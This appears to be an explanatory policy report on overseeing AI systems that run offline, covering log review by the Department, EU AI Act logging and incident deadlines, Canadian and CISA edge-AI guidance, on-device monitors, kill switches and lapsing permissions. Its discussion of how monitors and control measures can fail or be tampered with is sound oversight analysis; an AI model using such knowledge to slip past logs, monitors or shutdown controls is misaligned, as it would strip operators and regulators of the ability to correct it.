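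Self-review also creates a conflict of interest. After the Key Largo crash, Tesla held the record and had an interest in what it showed. A military unit that reviews its own use of an AI system is in a similar position, especially if the record might contain evidence of an unlawful killing or illegal surveillance. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the necessary clearances could provide the independence that the unit and the supplier lack, if the unit preserves the records and hands them over.

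### The missing evidence on log review

The claim that government oversight is sufficient depends on what the Department does with its records after deployment. There is a good deal of public evidence about its tests before deployment, but almost none about what it does with those records.

Lin's order establishes that a safeguard records risk scores, but not who, if anyone, reads them, how often they do so, or what score leads to an investigation. It also doesn't show whether the Department stores the model's answers and actions together with the prompts. A score based on the prompt alone can miss a harmful answer to an innocent question, or an action the model takes after reading a misleading document.

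The Department did mention one audit, which Michael described as a search for "malicious or unintended software intrusions" in Anthropic's technology. The Department didn't claim in court that it had found any wrongdoing. Such an audit looks for tampering with the software. It wouldn't show whether a unit had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, whether analysts had relied on false answers, or whether the error rate had risen since approval.

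Reviewing the scores properly would take a lot of work. Suppose users send a million prompts a month and 10 of them involve a prohibited use. A scoring program that catches 90% of prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find 9 of the 10 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person more than eight working weeks. A safeguard can therefore record every score correctly but provide no real oversight if nobody has assigned staff to review the flagged prompts.

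The Department may well have such staff. Agencies have legitimate reasons to keep their monitoring methods secret, and the lawsuits were about Anthropic's exclusion, so neither side had to prove how the Department reviews its logs. But without public evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the Department's oversight makes up for what the developer can't see.

The Department could publish some of the missing information without revealing any operation. It could report how many prompts its systems scored in a year, what share a person reviewed, the median time before review, and how many reviews led to a change or a stop order. It could also state whether the reviewers belonged to the unit using the model. A cleared inspector could check these figures against the logs.

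## What the European Union's AI Act requires of logs from an offline system

Contracts decided who could read the records on the classified networks, but for many civilian AI systems in Europe, the European Union's AI Act partly decides this. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. It also sets a minimum time for keeping the logs and deadlines for reporting deaths and other serious incidents, but it doesn't set a maximum time between uploads.

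The Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer".

### Which systems the Act covers, and when

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. If the invented clinic were in an EU country, its X-ray reader would fall into the second group as a medical device. A clinic in Vietnam or Nigeria would normally be outside the Act.

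Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. Rules such as UN Regulation 157 govern a car's recorder instead. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same category, and the European Commission must now add equivalent duties on logs, monitoring and incidents to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It would therefore not require logs from a European version of Claude Gov. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its network connection, so the Act still covers an AI system on an air-gapped hospital computer. A developer that sells the same X-ray reader to hospitals and an army has to make the product comply, although the Act doesn't cover the army's own use.

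None of the logging rules apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, which cover recording, human oversight and log retention, will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products such as the X-ray reader. The amendments did not change the wording of these four articles.

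Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in a different chapter and kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as shown in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. They probably have little practical effect so far, because they concern high-risk systems and the article that defines most of those systems has been postponed.

Many devices will stay outside the rules for longer. If a developer has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The new version of Lunit's X-ray software that Codlin and colleagues tested flagged far more people at the old threshold, which looks like a significant change. A privately run clinic that never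 updated its software could remain exempt indefinitely, so the rule gives the developer a reason to put off updates.

The Commission may also limit some requirements for Annex I products where another safety law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. It can limit the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not the operator's duty to keep logs in Article 26.

### What the device has to record

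Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the developer's monitoring after sale, and let the operator monitor the system in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

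The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that identify faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for other high-risk systems, such as software that reads X-rays. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance page, mistakenly presents nearly the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

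A reviewer has to infer from the three purposes which fields the clinic's log needs. It needs the software version, because a substantial modification would be hard to identify without it. Whether it also needs the threshold, the image or the health worker's response is debatable. The nine-field MedLog record would serve all three purposes well. The minimal record of header, model and output might be enough, but it would give an operator little information for monitoring the system. Article 12 also doesn't specify how to protect the log, so it doesn't require hash chains or anchoring, though the Act's separate cybersecurity article may require some protection against tampering.

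### Logs "under their control"

Article 19 requires developers to keep the automatically generated logs, but only those "under their control", and Article 26 requires the same of operators. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

The Act doesn't define control. If the log exists only on the clinic's laptop and the developer has no remote access, only the clinic can keep it. Once the log reaches the developer's server, the developer controls that copy and has to keep it too. Control is harder to assign when the clinic stores a log it can't open because the developer encrypted it in a proprietary format. The clinic can preserve or destroy the file, but only the developer can use it. The police were in roughly the clinic's position after they took the crashed Tesla's Autopilot computer.

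A sensible reading is that anyone who can delete a copy controls that copy. In the encrypted case, the clinic would then have to keep the file, and the developer would have to keep whatever it needs to open it. A developer might prefer to define control as physical access, because it could then sell thousands of offline devices without having to keep their logs. Article 19 does not clearly rule this out. It would be wiser for the developer and the clinic to agree by contract on who stores the log, who can read it and who pays for the disk than to leave these questions to a court.

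### A buffer that overwrites itself

The clinic makes about 7,300 readings in six months. The log entries would take up less than 4 MB at the size Agent Flight Recorder uses, so a lack of storage would not justify losing them. The images would take up 73 to 220 GB. A machine with room for 30,000 images could hold them all, but a cheaper device might not.

The Act doesn't say whether an input such as an X-ray counts as part of the log. If the image doesn't count, the Act would let the device delete it after a week and keep an entry that refers to a missing file. The clinic would still meet the six-month rule, but a reviewer couldn't rerun the reading. Medical-records law may require the clinic to keep the image anyway.

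A buffer that overwrites entries before six months have passed doesn't meet the retention rule by itself. The system as a whole can still meet it if the device holds each entry until the archive confirms receipt and the archive keeps its copy for the full period. An operator that lets the device erase unsent entries can't reasonably argue that they were no longer under its control, because it controlled them until they were erased.

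The six-month minimum can also be too short. Suppose a device connects once a year and deletes each entry after exactly six months. At 40 readings a day, about 7,300 of the year's 14,600 entries would be gone before anyone elsewhere could see them, even though the operator had kept every entry for the minimum period. A regulator could argue strongly that six months isn't a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" for such a device, but the rule would protect the records only if the regulator won that argument.

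The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office a power that could help after an incident. For certain systems, mainly those built by the company that made the underlying general-purpose model, the Office can order a company to retain all the data the Office needs to check compliance. If a device is offline, the order would have to reach whoever has it by telephone or courier, since the device might overwrite the evidence before its next connection.

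### No duty to upload

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the technology and its risks. The data "may be provided" by operators or come from other sources. The article sets no upload interval and doesn't require the logs themselves to leave the device. A developer could collect error reports by telephone, visit a sample of clinics once a year, or buy back old machines and examine their disks.

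The developer must write a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect. The Commission had to adopt a binding template for these plans, which could have included a field for the upload interval, but the European Union removed its power to do so in July 2026 to give developers more flexibility. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

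A maximum interval between connections can still become binding through the device's instructions. The developer must use them to explain, where relevant, how the operator can collect, store and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires the operator to follow them. If the instructions require a connection at least every 14 days, a clinic that stays offline for two months is in breach. However, the developer decides whether to include an interval and how long it is.

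Article 14, on human oversight, has stricter timing. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They can be on site and don't need to see the log. A trained health worker at the clinic who can overrule the X-ray reader could satisfy Article 14 during two weeks with no connection. A reviewer who opens the records on day 17 couldn't satisfy it for a reading made on day 2. As Beshane notes, logging can support human oversight but doesn't meet the duty by itself.

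### A death on day 2

The delay has its clearest legal consequences for serious-incident reports. Suppose that on day 2 the clinic's software misses advanced tuberculosis on a patient's X-ray. The clinic sends the patient home, and the patient dies that evening. The clinic uploads its log on day 14, and a reviewer at the developer finds the misreading on day 17.

For a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and deaths are reported under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The calculation below therefore treats the clinic's reader as if Article 73 applied in full, as it could to an offline AI safety system on a gas network.

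The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer to report a death immediately after establishing or suspecting that the AI system was the cause. The report is due no later than 10 days after the developer or, "where applicable", the operator learns of the incident.

| Who becomes aware, and when | Last day to report | Time since the death |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic, on day 2 | Day 12 | 10 days |
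| The developer, on day 17 | Day 27 | 25 days |

If the clinic's awareness counts, the deadline passes two days before the log reaches the developer. If only the developer's awareness counts, the report can lawfully arrive 15 days later. For a serious injury without a death, the limit is 15 days, so the two dates would be day 17 and day 32.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) doesn't settle which is right. It counts the 10 days from when the developer becomes aware, and the law firm Freshfields summarises its general 15-day limit in the same way. But for the two-day limit on reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the draft refers to the awareness of the "provider/deployer".

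The words "where applicable" probably refer to a case in Article 26. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the developer, Article 73 applies to the operator, and the reporting deadline runs from when the operator became aware of the incident. This reading is fairer to a developer that nobody has told about a death, but it also lets a developer report later if it takes longer to find out.

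Either way, much depends on what the clinic knew. Staff who learned of the death on day 2 might have had no reason to suspect the software. A serious incident is a malfunction or similar event that leads to serious harm, so knowing about the harm alone may not mean that the clinic was aware of the incident. If a nurse looked at the X-ray again that evening and saw the disease, the clinic would find it much harder to argue that it wasn't aware.

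The clinic can remove most of the uncertainty by telephoning the developer on day 2. Both parties are then aware of the incident on the same day, so the deadline is day 12 under either interpretation. The log will still be at the clinic, but Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. Staff could read out the time of the reading, the score, the threshold and the software version, and the developer could add the full record after day 14. Article 26 also requires the operator to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If nobody connected the incident to the system and the fault persisted, the clinic would make about 1,040 more readings before a fix arrived over the link on day 28, a day after the later deadline.

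The draft guidance lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, although even good software misses some cases and one miss doesn't show that it is faulty. It also counts indirect harm, such as a wrong image analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A developer therefore shouldn't wait for enough data to prove drift before reporting a death.

After reporting, the developer has to investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings without first informing the authorities. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of such alterations. A device that updates itself whenever it connects could make one by accident, because when it connects on day 14 to upload the evidence, it might also install an update that replaces the version that made the error. An operator should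 set such devices to upload their logs and save a copy of the old version before they install anything.

The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the manufacturer became aware that it had to report it. If developers fill in the form honestly, regulators could subtract the incident date from the detection date to see for which products harm goes undiscovered longest.

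For the real X-ray reader, the Medical Device Regulation also sets a 10-day limit for reporting deaths, which starts when the manufacturer becomes aware. Without a call from the clinic, the report would be due on day 27. Article 73 would still apply if the software breached fundamental rights, for instance by missing far more cases in one ethnic group. The draft guidance would limit this to significant, large-scale interference with those rights. No single clinic visit would reveal such a pattern, so the developer would probably become aware of it only after pooling many logs.

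### The unfinished standards

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) found that the Act gives developers "limited operational guidance", even for recruitment software with a good connection. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. If a developer follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the developer is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

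Two standards on AI logging are in preparation. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, preview, 2025), and by June 2026 it had reached the final-draft stage (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The European standard, prEN 18229-1, had then just reached the earlier stage of public enquiry. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*), and the European edition of the international standard is planned for 14 June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). Both dates fall before the logging rules start to apply, but a one-year delay would leave no time before the rules apply to Annex III systems.

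Neither standard's public summary mentions offline operation. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The summary of prEN 18229-1 describes terminology, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. Documents this general are unlikely to set one upload interval for a clinic, a bank and a border post, but they could usefully require every log to record when the device was offline, how many entries it lost and when each entry reached the archive. Developers of offline devices should check the final texts for these requirements and build in any that are missing.

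### What privacy law allows

A log that contains everything a reviewer might need would also contain a lot of information about patients. The amended AI Act states that EU data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still applies to personal data processed under the Act. Articles 19 and 26 allow that law to change the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It gives extra protection to health data, which includes every X-ray at the clinic. The clinic needs the images to treat its patients, but that doesn't automatically justify the developer holding copies. The developer needs its own legal basis or a contract to process the images on the clinic's behalf, and further rules apply if its servers are outside the EU.

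The clinic can often avoid sending most of the images. Each fortnight, it could upload all 560 log entries with a code in place of each patient's name, keep the images locally, and send only the random sample of them that a reviewer needs to estimate accuracy. Entries with a code are still personal data if someone can link the code to a patient, so the developer has to protect them as well. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stores fingerprints of prompts instead of the prompts themselves. This protects privacy better only if outsiders can't guess the contents, and a reviewer can't rerun a prompt unless the original is kept elsewhere.

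Checking for discrimination is harder, because the reviewer may need to know each patient's ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows developers and operators of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. Nobody may pass the sensitive data to other parties, and the organisation must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A clinic that relied on this article couldn't send its patients' ethnicity to the developer. It could run the comparison itself and send only the totals, but with about 56 flagged patients a fortnight, it would take a long time to detect any bias.

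### Should the law set a maximum interval?

The Act's flexible wording has considerable advantages. High-risk systems include recruitment software that is never offline and medical devices in places that barely have electricity. A 14-day upload deadline would be far too lax for the first and could be impossible for the second to meet. A strict deadline could force a small clinic to pay for a satellite link or a courier, and some clinics would give up a useful tool instead. More frequent uploads also move more personal data, and some sites, such as prisons, restrict connections for good reasons. The European Union took a similar view of monitoring plans in the 2026 amendments, saying that it should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary.

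The main argument for a maximum is that the other deadlines depend on it. If the 10 days start when the developer becomes aware, and the developer learns of incidents only from the logs, the latest lawful report of a death comes

*T* + *r* + 10

days after it, where *T* is the upload interval and *r* is the time the review takes. With a link every 14 days and a 3-day review, that is 27 days. With a link every 90 days, it is 103. The draft guidance describes Article 73 as an early warning system, and a warning that can lawfully take more than three months isn't early. A developer that reviews its logs slowly also gets more time to report than one that reviews them promptly, which is the wrong incentive.

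The rules could require developers to state a maximum interval between uploads for each product in the monitoring plan, justify it by the harm that an unnoticed fault could do, and repeat it in the instructions. This would be better than setting no interval, and a single interval for all devices would be a mistake. The plan would also say what the operator must do when the device misses a connection. Two limits could apply to everyone. No device may delete a log entry until the entry has been uploaded and someone has had time to review it, and a suspected death or serious injury must be reported by telephone the same day. The clinic would need a few megabytes of storage and would have to make an occasional call.

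Some developers would set themselves a generous interval. Regulators could challenge it, and hospitals could compare products if the figures were public. The Commission could start without new legislation by putting the interval into the voluntary template it must publish by September 2027.

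## Controls that work during the gap: Canada's guidance for AI at the network edge

The EU's AI Act sets no maximum time between uploads, so safety between them depends on controls that work without a connection. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, published guidance on securing AI in edge devices, including phones, drones, factory controllers and medical diagnostic devices.

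The Centre warns that offline operation can delay patching and oversight, and that autonomous systems may act faster than people can intervene. Its guidance is not legally binding and sets no maximum time offline, so a clinic could follow all of it and still connect only once a year.

### What the Canadian guidance recommends

The Centre wants each device to collect telemetry, meaning measurements of its own condition. The minimum is logins, resource use, connection problems and errors. The device should also record how many outputs the model produced, how confident it was, how long it took and what actions it took on its own. Security specialists should add hashes of the firmware and the model, and data on the health of the sensors. Telemetry helps show whether the whole machine is working, while a MedLog record helps a reviewer examine one patient's reading. At the invented clinic, the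 sensor data might reveal a failing X-ray detector, which a hash of the model could not detect.

The device should sign its logs and buffer them until it can send them. The Centre doesn't mention destroying old keys or anchoring, so an intruder who takes over the device could still sign a rewritten log.

It also recommends alerts for drift, tampering and gaps in the connection. If the software that checks for drift and tampering runs on a central server, it can't raise an alert until the next upload. An alert for a missed connection needs no data from the device. If the clinic is due to connect on day 14 and doesn't, the server can raise an alert on day 15, and someone can phone the clinic.

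The Centre recommends protections on the device that keep working when cloud security services are unavailable. When the device crosses a set threshold, these protections might isolate it, limit how fast it acts or switch it to a failsafe mode. The Centre also recommends remote wiping of stolen devices, but this needs a connection, so a thief can prevent it by keeping the device offline.

Every autonomous or safety-relevant system should also have a kill switch, an override or an independent shutdown mechanism. The Centre says that these should not rely on the AI's cooperation and that operators should test them regularly. A stop button that works by sending a request to the AI software is useless if the software has frozen. Where AI controls equipment, the Centre suggests emergency stops or spring-return valves, which a spring moves to a safe position. The clinic can unplug its laptop, but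 it then needs another way to screen patients.

### The principles for physical equipment

Seven months earlier, nine agencies from seven countries, including the Canadian Centre, had issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. These principles are also voluntary and set no maximum time offline.

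They are stricter than the Canadian guidance about what AI may control. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and should set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Under the Canadian guidance, the operator decides which actions need human approval and how much independence the AI should have, given the risk.

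The two documents also address different workplaces. A power plant usually has engineers on site, older automation to fall back on and good reason to fear intruders. CISA therefore prefers designs that push data out of the plant without giving outsiders permanent access. This helps a remote reviewer get the records but can slow down sending back a fix. The Canadian guidance focuses more on devices in public or uncontrolled places, where nobody may be watching. The clinic is closer to the second case, and it has no older automation to take over from the X-ray reader.

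Neither document reports how well its recommended controls have worked in practice. Evidence from other sources varies widely among the four main substitutes for remote review: fixed limits, an on-device monitor, a local person who can stop the system, and permission that expires without contact.

### Fixed limits on action

A fixed limit blocks an action regardless of why the AI system chose it. For example, Perseverance's planner can't move the times set aside for communication, and a rover with a serious fault enters safe mode. The strictest limit is to keep a model off disconnected devices, as OpenAI did in its agreement with the Department of War.

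The clinic could let the software add patients to the list for sputum tests but never remove anyone a health worker had put there. If a new version scored everyone too low, patients with an obvious cough would still get tested. This rule would not help patients without symptoms whom the software wrongly cleared, nor would it prevent unnecessary referrals. A daily cap on referrals would reduce those, but in an outbreak it would turn away people who were ill.

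Someone therefore has to work out beforehand which outcomes are never acceptable and build in limits that the AI can't change. People can still tamper with these limits. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who raises a pressure alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch.

Fixed limits have long been used in industrial equipment, where engineers often know which pressure or temperature is dangerous. That history is little evidence that they would work for AI that reads X-rays, because a score of 0.2 can be right for one patient and wrong for another.

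### A monitor on the device

A monitor can warn staff on the day something goes wrong. One example is the running total of flags described earlier, which shows that the rate has changed but not which readings are wrong.

To check individual readings, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to do the same job as a commercial program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. They counted how many of the five agreed with the program on each scan. This requires no access to the program's inner workings, so an operator could use the method without the developer's cooperation. They tested it on 2,919 scans:

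| | All five models agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Program was right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Program was wrong | 138 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed with the program on 77% of its errors. But the program was right in 65% of the cases with any disagreement, so warning staff every time would soon exhaust them. Fang and colleagues used stricter rules. Their monitor advised less confidence in a positive result if no more than two models agreed with it, and in a negative result only if none did.

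The method worked much better for positive results than for negative ones. When 5% of patients had bleeding, the warnings about negative results produced false alarms in 1.4% of cases and improved accuracy by only 0.41% in relative terms. This is discouraging for the clinic, where few patients have tuberculosis and the most dangerous error is to clear someone who has it.

The monitor can also fail on the same images as the program. In most of the 138 errors that all five models missed, the bleeding was very faint or something else in the scan looked like blood. If the clinic's X-ray detector were damaged, the reader and its monitor would receive the same bad image.

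Building such a monitor takes a lot of labelled data. Fang and colleagues had 18,370 scans for training, and the benefit of adding more levelled off after about 10,000. The clinic would also need a computer able to run the extra models and someone to act on the warnings. The study used stored scans, so it doesn't show how staff would respond to the monitor or whether it would prevent harm at an offline site.

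### A local person who can stop the system

A health worker can notice things that are in neither the image nor the log. If a patient is coughing blood and the software gives a score of 0.05, the worker can order a sputum test immediately. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

People are much worse at catching plausible errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so results with a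 real product may differ.

Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

Combining a person with a monitor looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and its advice contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two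 cues helped. An offline clinic would also need to run the checking models locally.

All three experiments tested whether doctors accept bad advice on particular cases, not whether a nurse with 40 patients waiting would switch off a faulty machine. To do that, the nurse needs written authority to stop it without first calling a manager or the developer, and an assurance that nobody will punish an unnecessary stop made in good faith. The clinic also needs staff who can still work without the machine. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

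### Permission that lapses without contact

The clinic's server could give the reader a signed permission with an expiry date each time they connect. The reader would check it before every image and stop giving results once it had expired. This would limit how long any fault can continue, including one nobody thought to look for. It would also eventually disable a stolen reader, even if the thief never connects it.

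The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security similarly recommends short-lived credentials for access to other systems, but it doesn't recommend that the AI model itself stop working when they expire.

Suppose the clinic's permission lasts 10 days and the device still connects only every 14 days. At 40 readings a day, the device makes 400 unsupervised readings per cycle instead of 560, and the clinic has no reader for the last four days. In general, with *n* readings a day, a connection every *T* days and a shorter limit of *L* days, the device makes *nL* unsupervised readings per cycle and the clinic loses *n*(*T* − *L*) readings.

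The limit also reduces the number of faulty readings. Without it, a fault that starts at a random moment affects an average of 840 readings before the fix arrives. With it, the average is 600, from five more working days in the current cycle and all ten in the next. But the limit reduces good and faulty readings by the same 29%, so the clinic could get the same result by switching off the reader two days a week.

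A limit shorter than the normal interval therefore makes sense only if the risk grows as the days pass, perhaps because a setting gradually drifts or because news of a dangerous fault may be waiting at the server. Let *p* be the chance that the reader is faulty after day 10. Let *b* be the benefit of a sound reading compared with no reading, and *h* the harm of a faulty one compared with no reading. Stopping is better if

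*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

If a faulty reading does as much harm as a sound one does good, the reader should stop only when the reading is more likely than not to be faulty. If the harm is nine times as great, a 10% chance of a fault is enough reason to stop.

For the clinic, losing the service could well be worse. The four days without a reader would affect 160 patients per cycle. The reader would normally have flagged 16 of them, and if about 5% of those had tuberculosis, as in the Ugandan data, the clinic could miss roughly one case per cycle. Having a radiologist read the stored images later, or giving a sputum test to everyone with symptoms, might catch some of these cases. If the clinic can do neither, even a faulty reader that still finds half the cases may be better than none, unless staff treat a low score as a reason not to test someone who is obviously ill. A driverless truck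 is different because a fault can kill someone, while parking the truck usually loses only money.

A limit slightly longer than the normal interval is a better choice for the clinic:

| Permission lasts | Readings in a normal 14-day cycle | Days without the reader | Readings if the link fails for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 560 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 10 days | 400 | 4 | 400 |
| 17 days | 560 | 0 | 680 |

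The 17-day limit causes no disruption when the link arrives on time. If the link fails, staff have three days to arrange another way to renew the permission. They could telephone a reviewer and report how many readings and flags the device has logged since the last upload, and the log's latest fingerprint. After 400 readings, a device working normally would have about 40 flags, with a standard deviation of 6. If the count were 52 or more, the reviewer would have good reason to investigate before giving the clinic a code to extend the permission.

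A permission that expires doesn't catch any fault before its expiry date. It can also create a false sense of supervision. If the server renews it automatically whenever the device connects, the device will keep working even if nobody has opened its logs for a year. The server should renew the permission only if someone has reviewed the previous batch of logs. The device also needs a clock that staff can't turn back and an on-screen warning several days before it stops working.

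There appears to be no published field trial of lapsing permission on a medical AI device. The closest evidence comes from vehicles that stopped because they were waiting for remote help.

### Robotaxis that stopped and waited

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed replies.

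*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 cases in which cars stopped and waited for at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that roadside staff and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 vehicles. At a hearing in March, Waymo said it had 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars.

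The blackout also hit mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo attributed the stoppages mainly to the number of requests. The episode is therefore better evidence of the problems caused by waiting for permission than of those caused by losing a connection. An operator with a hundred clinics on one mobile network could face a similar rush of requests. In a long outage, all their permissions would lapse within about a fortnight of each other, and every clinic might telephone for a code.

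People on the scene could do little to help. KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Firefighters could ask remote staff to move a car, but the staff sometimes couldn't, and first responders moved two cars themselves. A California law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that reaches a person within 30 seconds. A control on the vehicle that a firefighter can use would be more dependable in a blackout that also takes down the telephone network.

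Waymo has since loosened its rule. According to Wang, the company's director of product management said at the hearing that Waymo can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to send a request. This should reduce the backlog, but a car that has already lost its connection won't receive the alert.

A similar stoppage in China is less informative. Cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, affecting at least 100 Baidu robotaxis, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which doesn't show whether the cars had lost contact with their operator.

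### Is a disconnected AI system ungoverned?

The engineer Steve Yates gives a stronger warning in *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), published by the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). He argues that an AI system whose governance depends on a connection is ungoverned whenever the connection fails. He uses "governance" to mean the mechanisms that limit what the AI may decide, enforce those limits, log the decisions and provide evidence afterwards.

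Yates compares AI with the programmable logic controllers that have run industrial equipment for decades. A controller in a chemical plant holds its own rules and safety interlocks, so it can close a valve without contacting a central server. People monitor the plant over the network, but the network doesn't control the valve. Companies using industrial AI moved the model to the machine but often left policy enforcement and compliance logging in the cloud. When the link drops, the model keeps making decisions without either. Even a connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

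This is a good argument against that design, but it doesn't apply to every offline AI system. Fixed limits, a local monitor and a person with a stop switch all keep working without a connection, and permissions designed to lapse do so when contact fails. A clinic with these controls is still governed by rules that people set before the connection dropped. Yates reaches much the same conclusion, recommending that the device handle enforcement, logging and proof of each decision, then reconcile its records with the server when the connection returns.

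Neither of Yates's two main examples shows an AI system causing harm while disconnected. In one, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian more than 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023. Yates acknowledges that the robotaxi was connected throughout, but argues that losing the connection could make such failures worse.

The other happened in August 2023 at a Queensland coal mine, which Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* identifies as Goonyella. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), communications failed on a circuit used by autonomous trucks, and an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications came back and a truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The truck damaged the excavator but injured nobody.

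The danger came when the link returned, a moment the Canadian guidance barely addresses. The inspectorate asks mines whether an alarm sounds before the trucks restart, and whether someone must first contact the operators on the circuit. After permission has lapsed, the clinic's reader should likewise upload its log, check the hashes and reread a few stored images with known scores before it resumes work, and a health worker should confirm the restart.

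The NSPE article also states that engineering guidance for AI with intermittent connections doesn't yet exist. The Canadian guidance now supplies part of it, including buffered logs, local protections and independent overrides. Yates also asks what happens if a developer recalls a model while the device is disconnected, which the Canadian guidance doesn't answer. The software's fixed limits and monitor were built before anyone knew about the problem behind the recall, and the health worker won't hear of it unless someone telephones. If nobody does, only the lapse rule guarantees that the clinic will stop using the recalled version. With a 17-day limit, it would stop no more than 17 days after the last contact.
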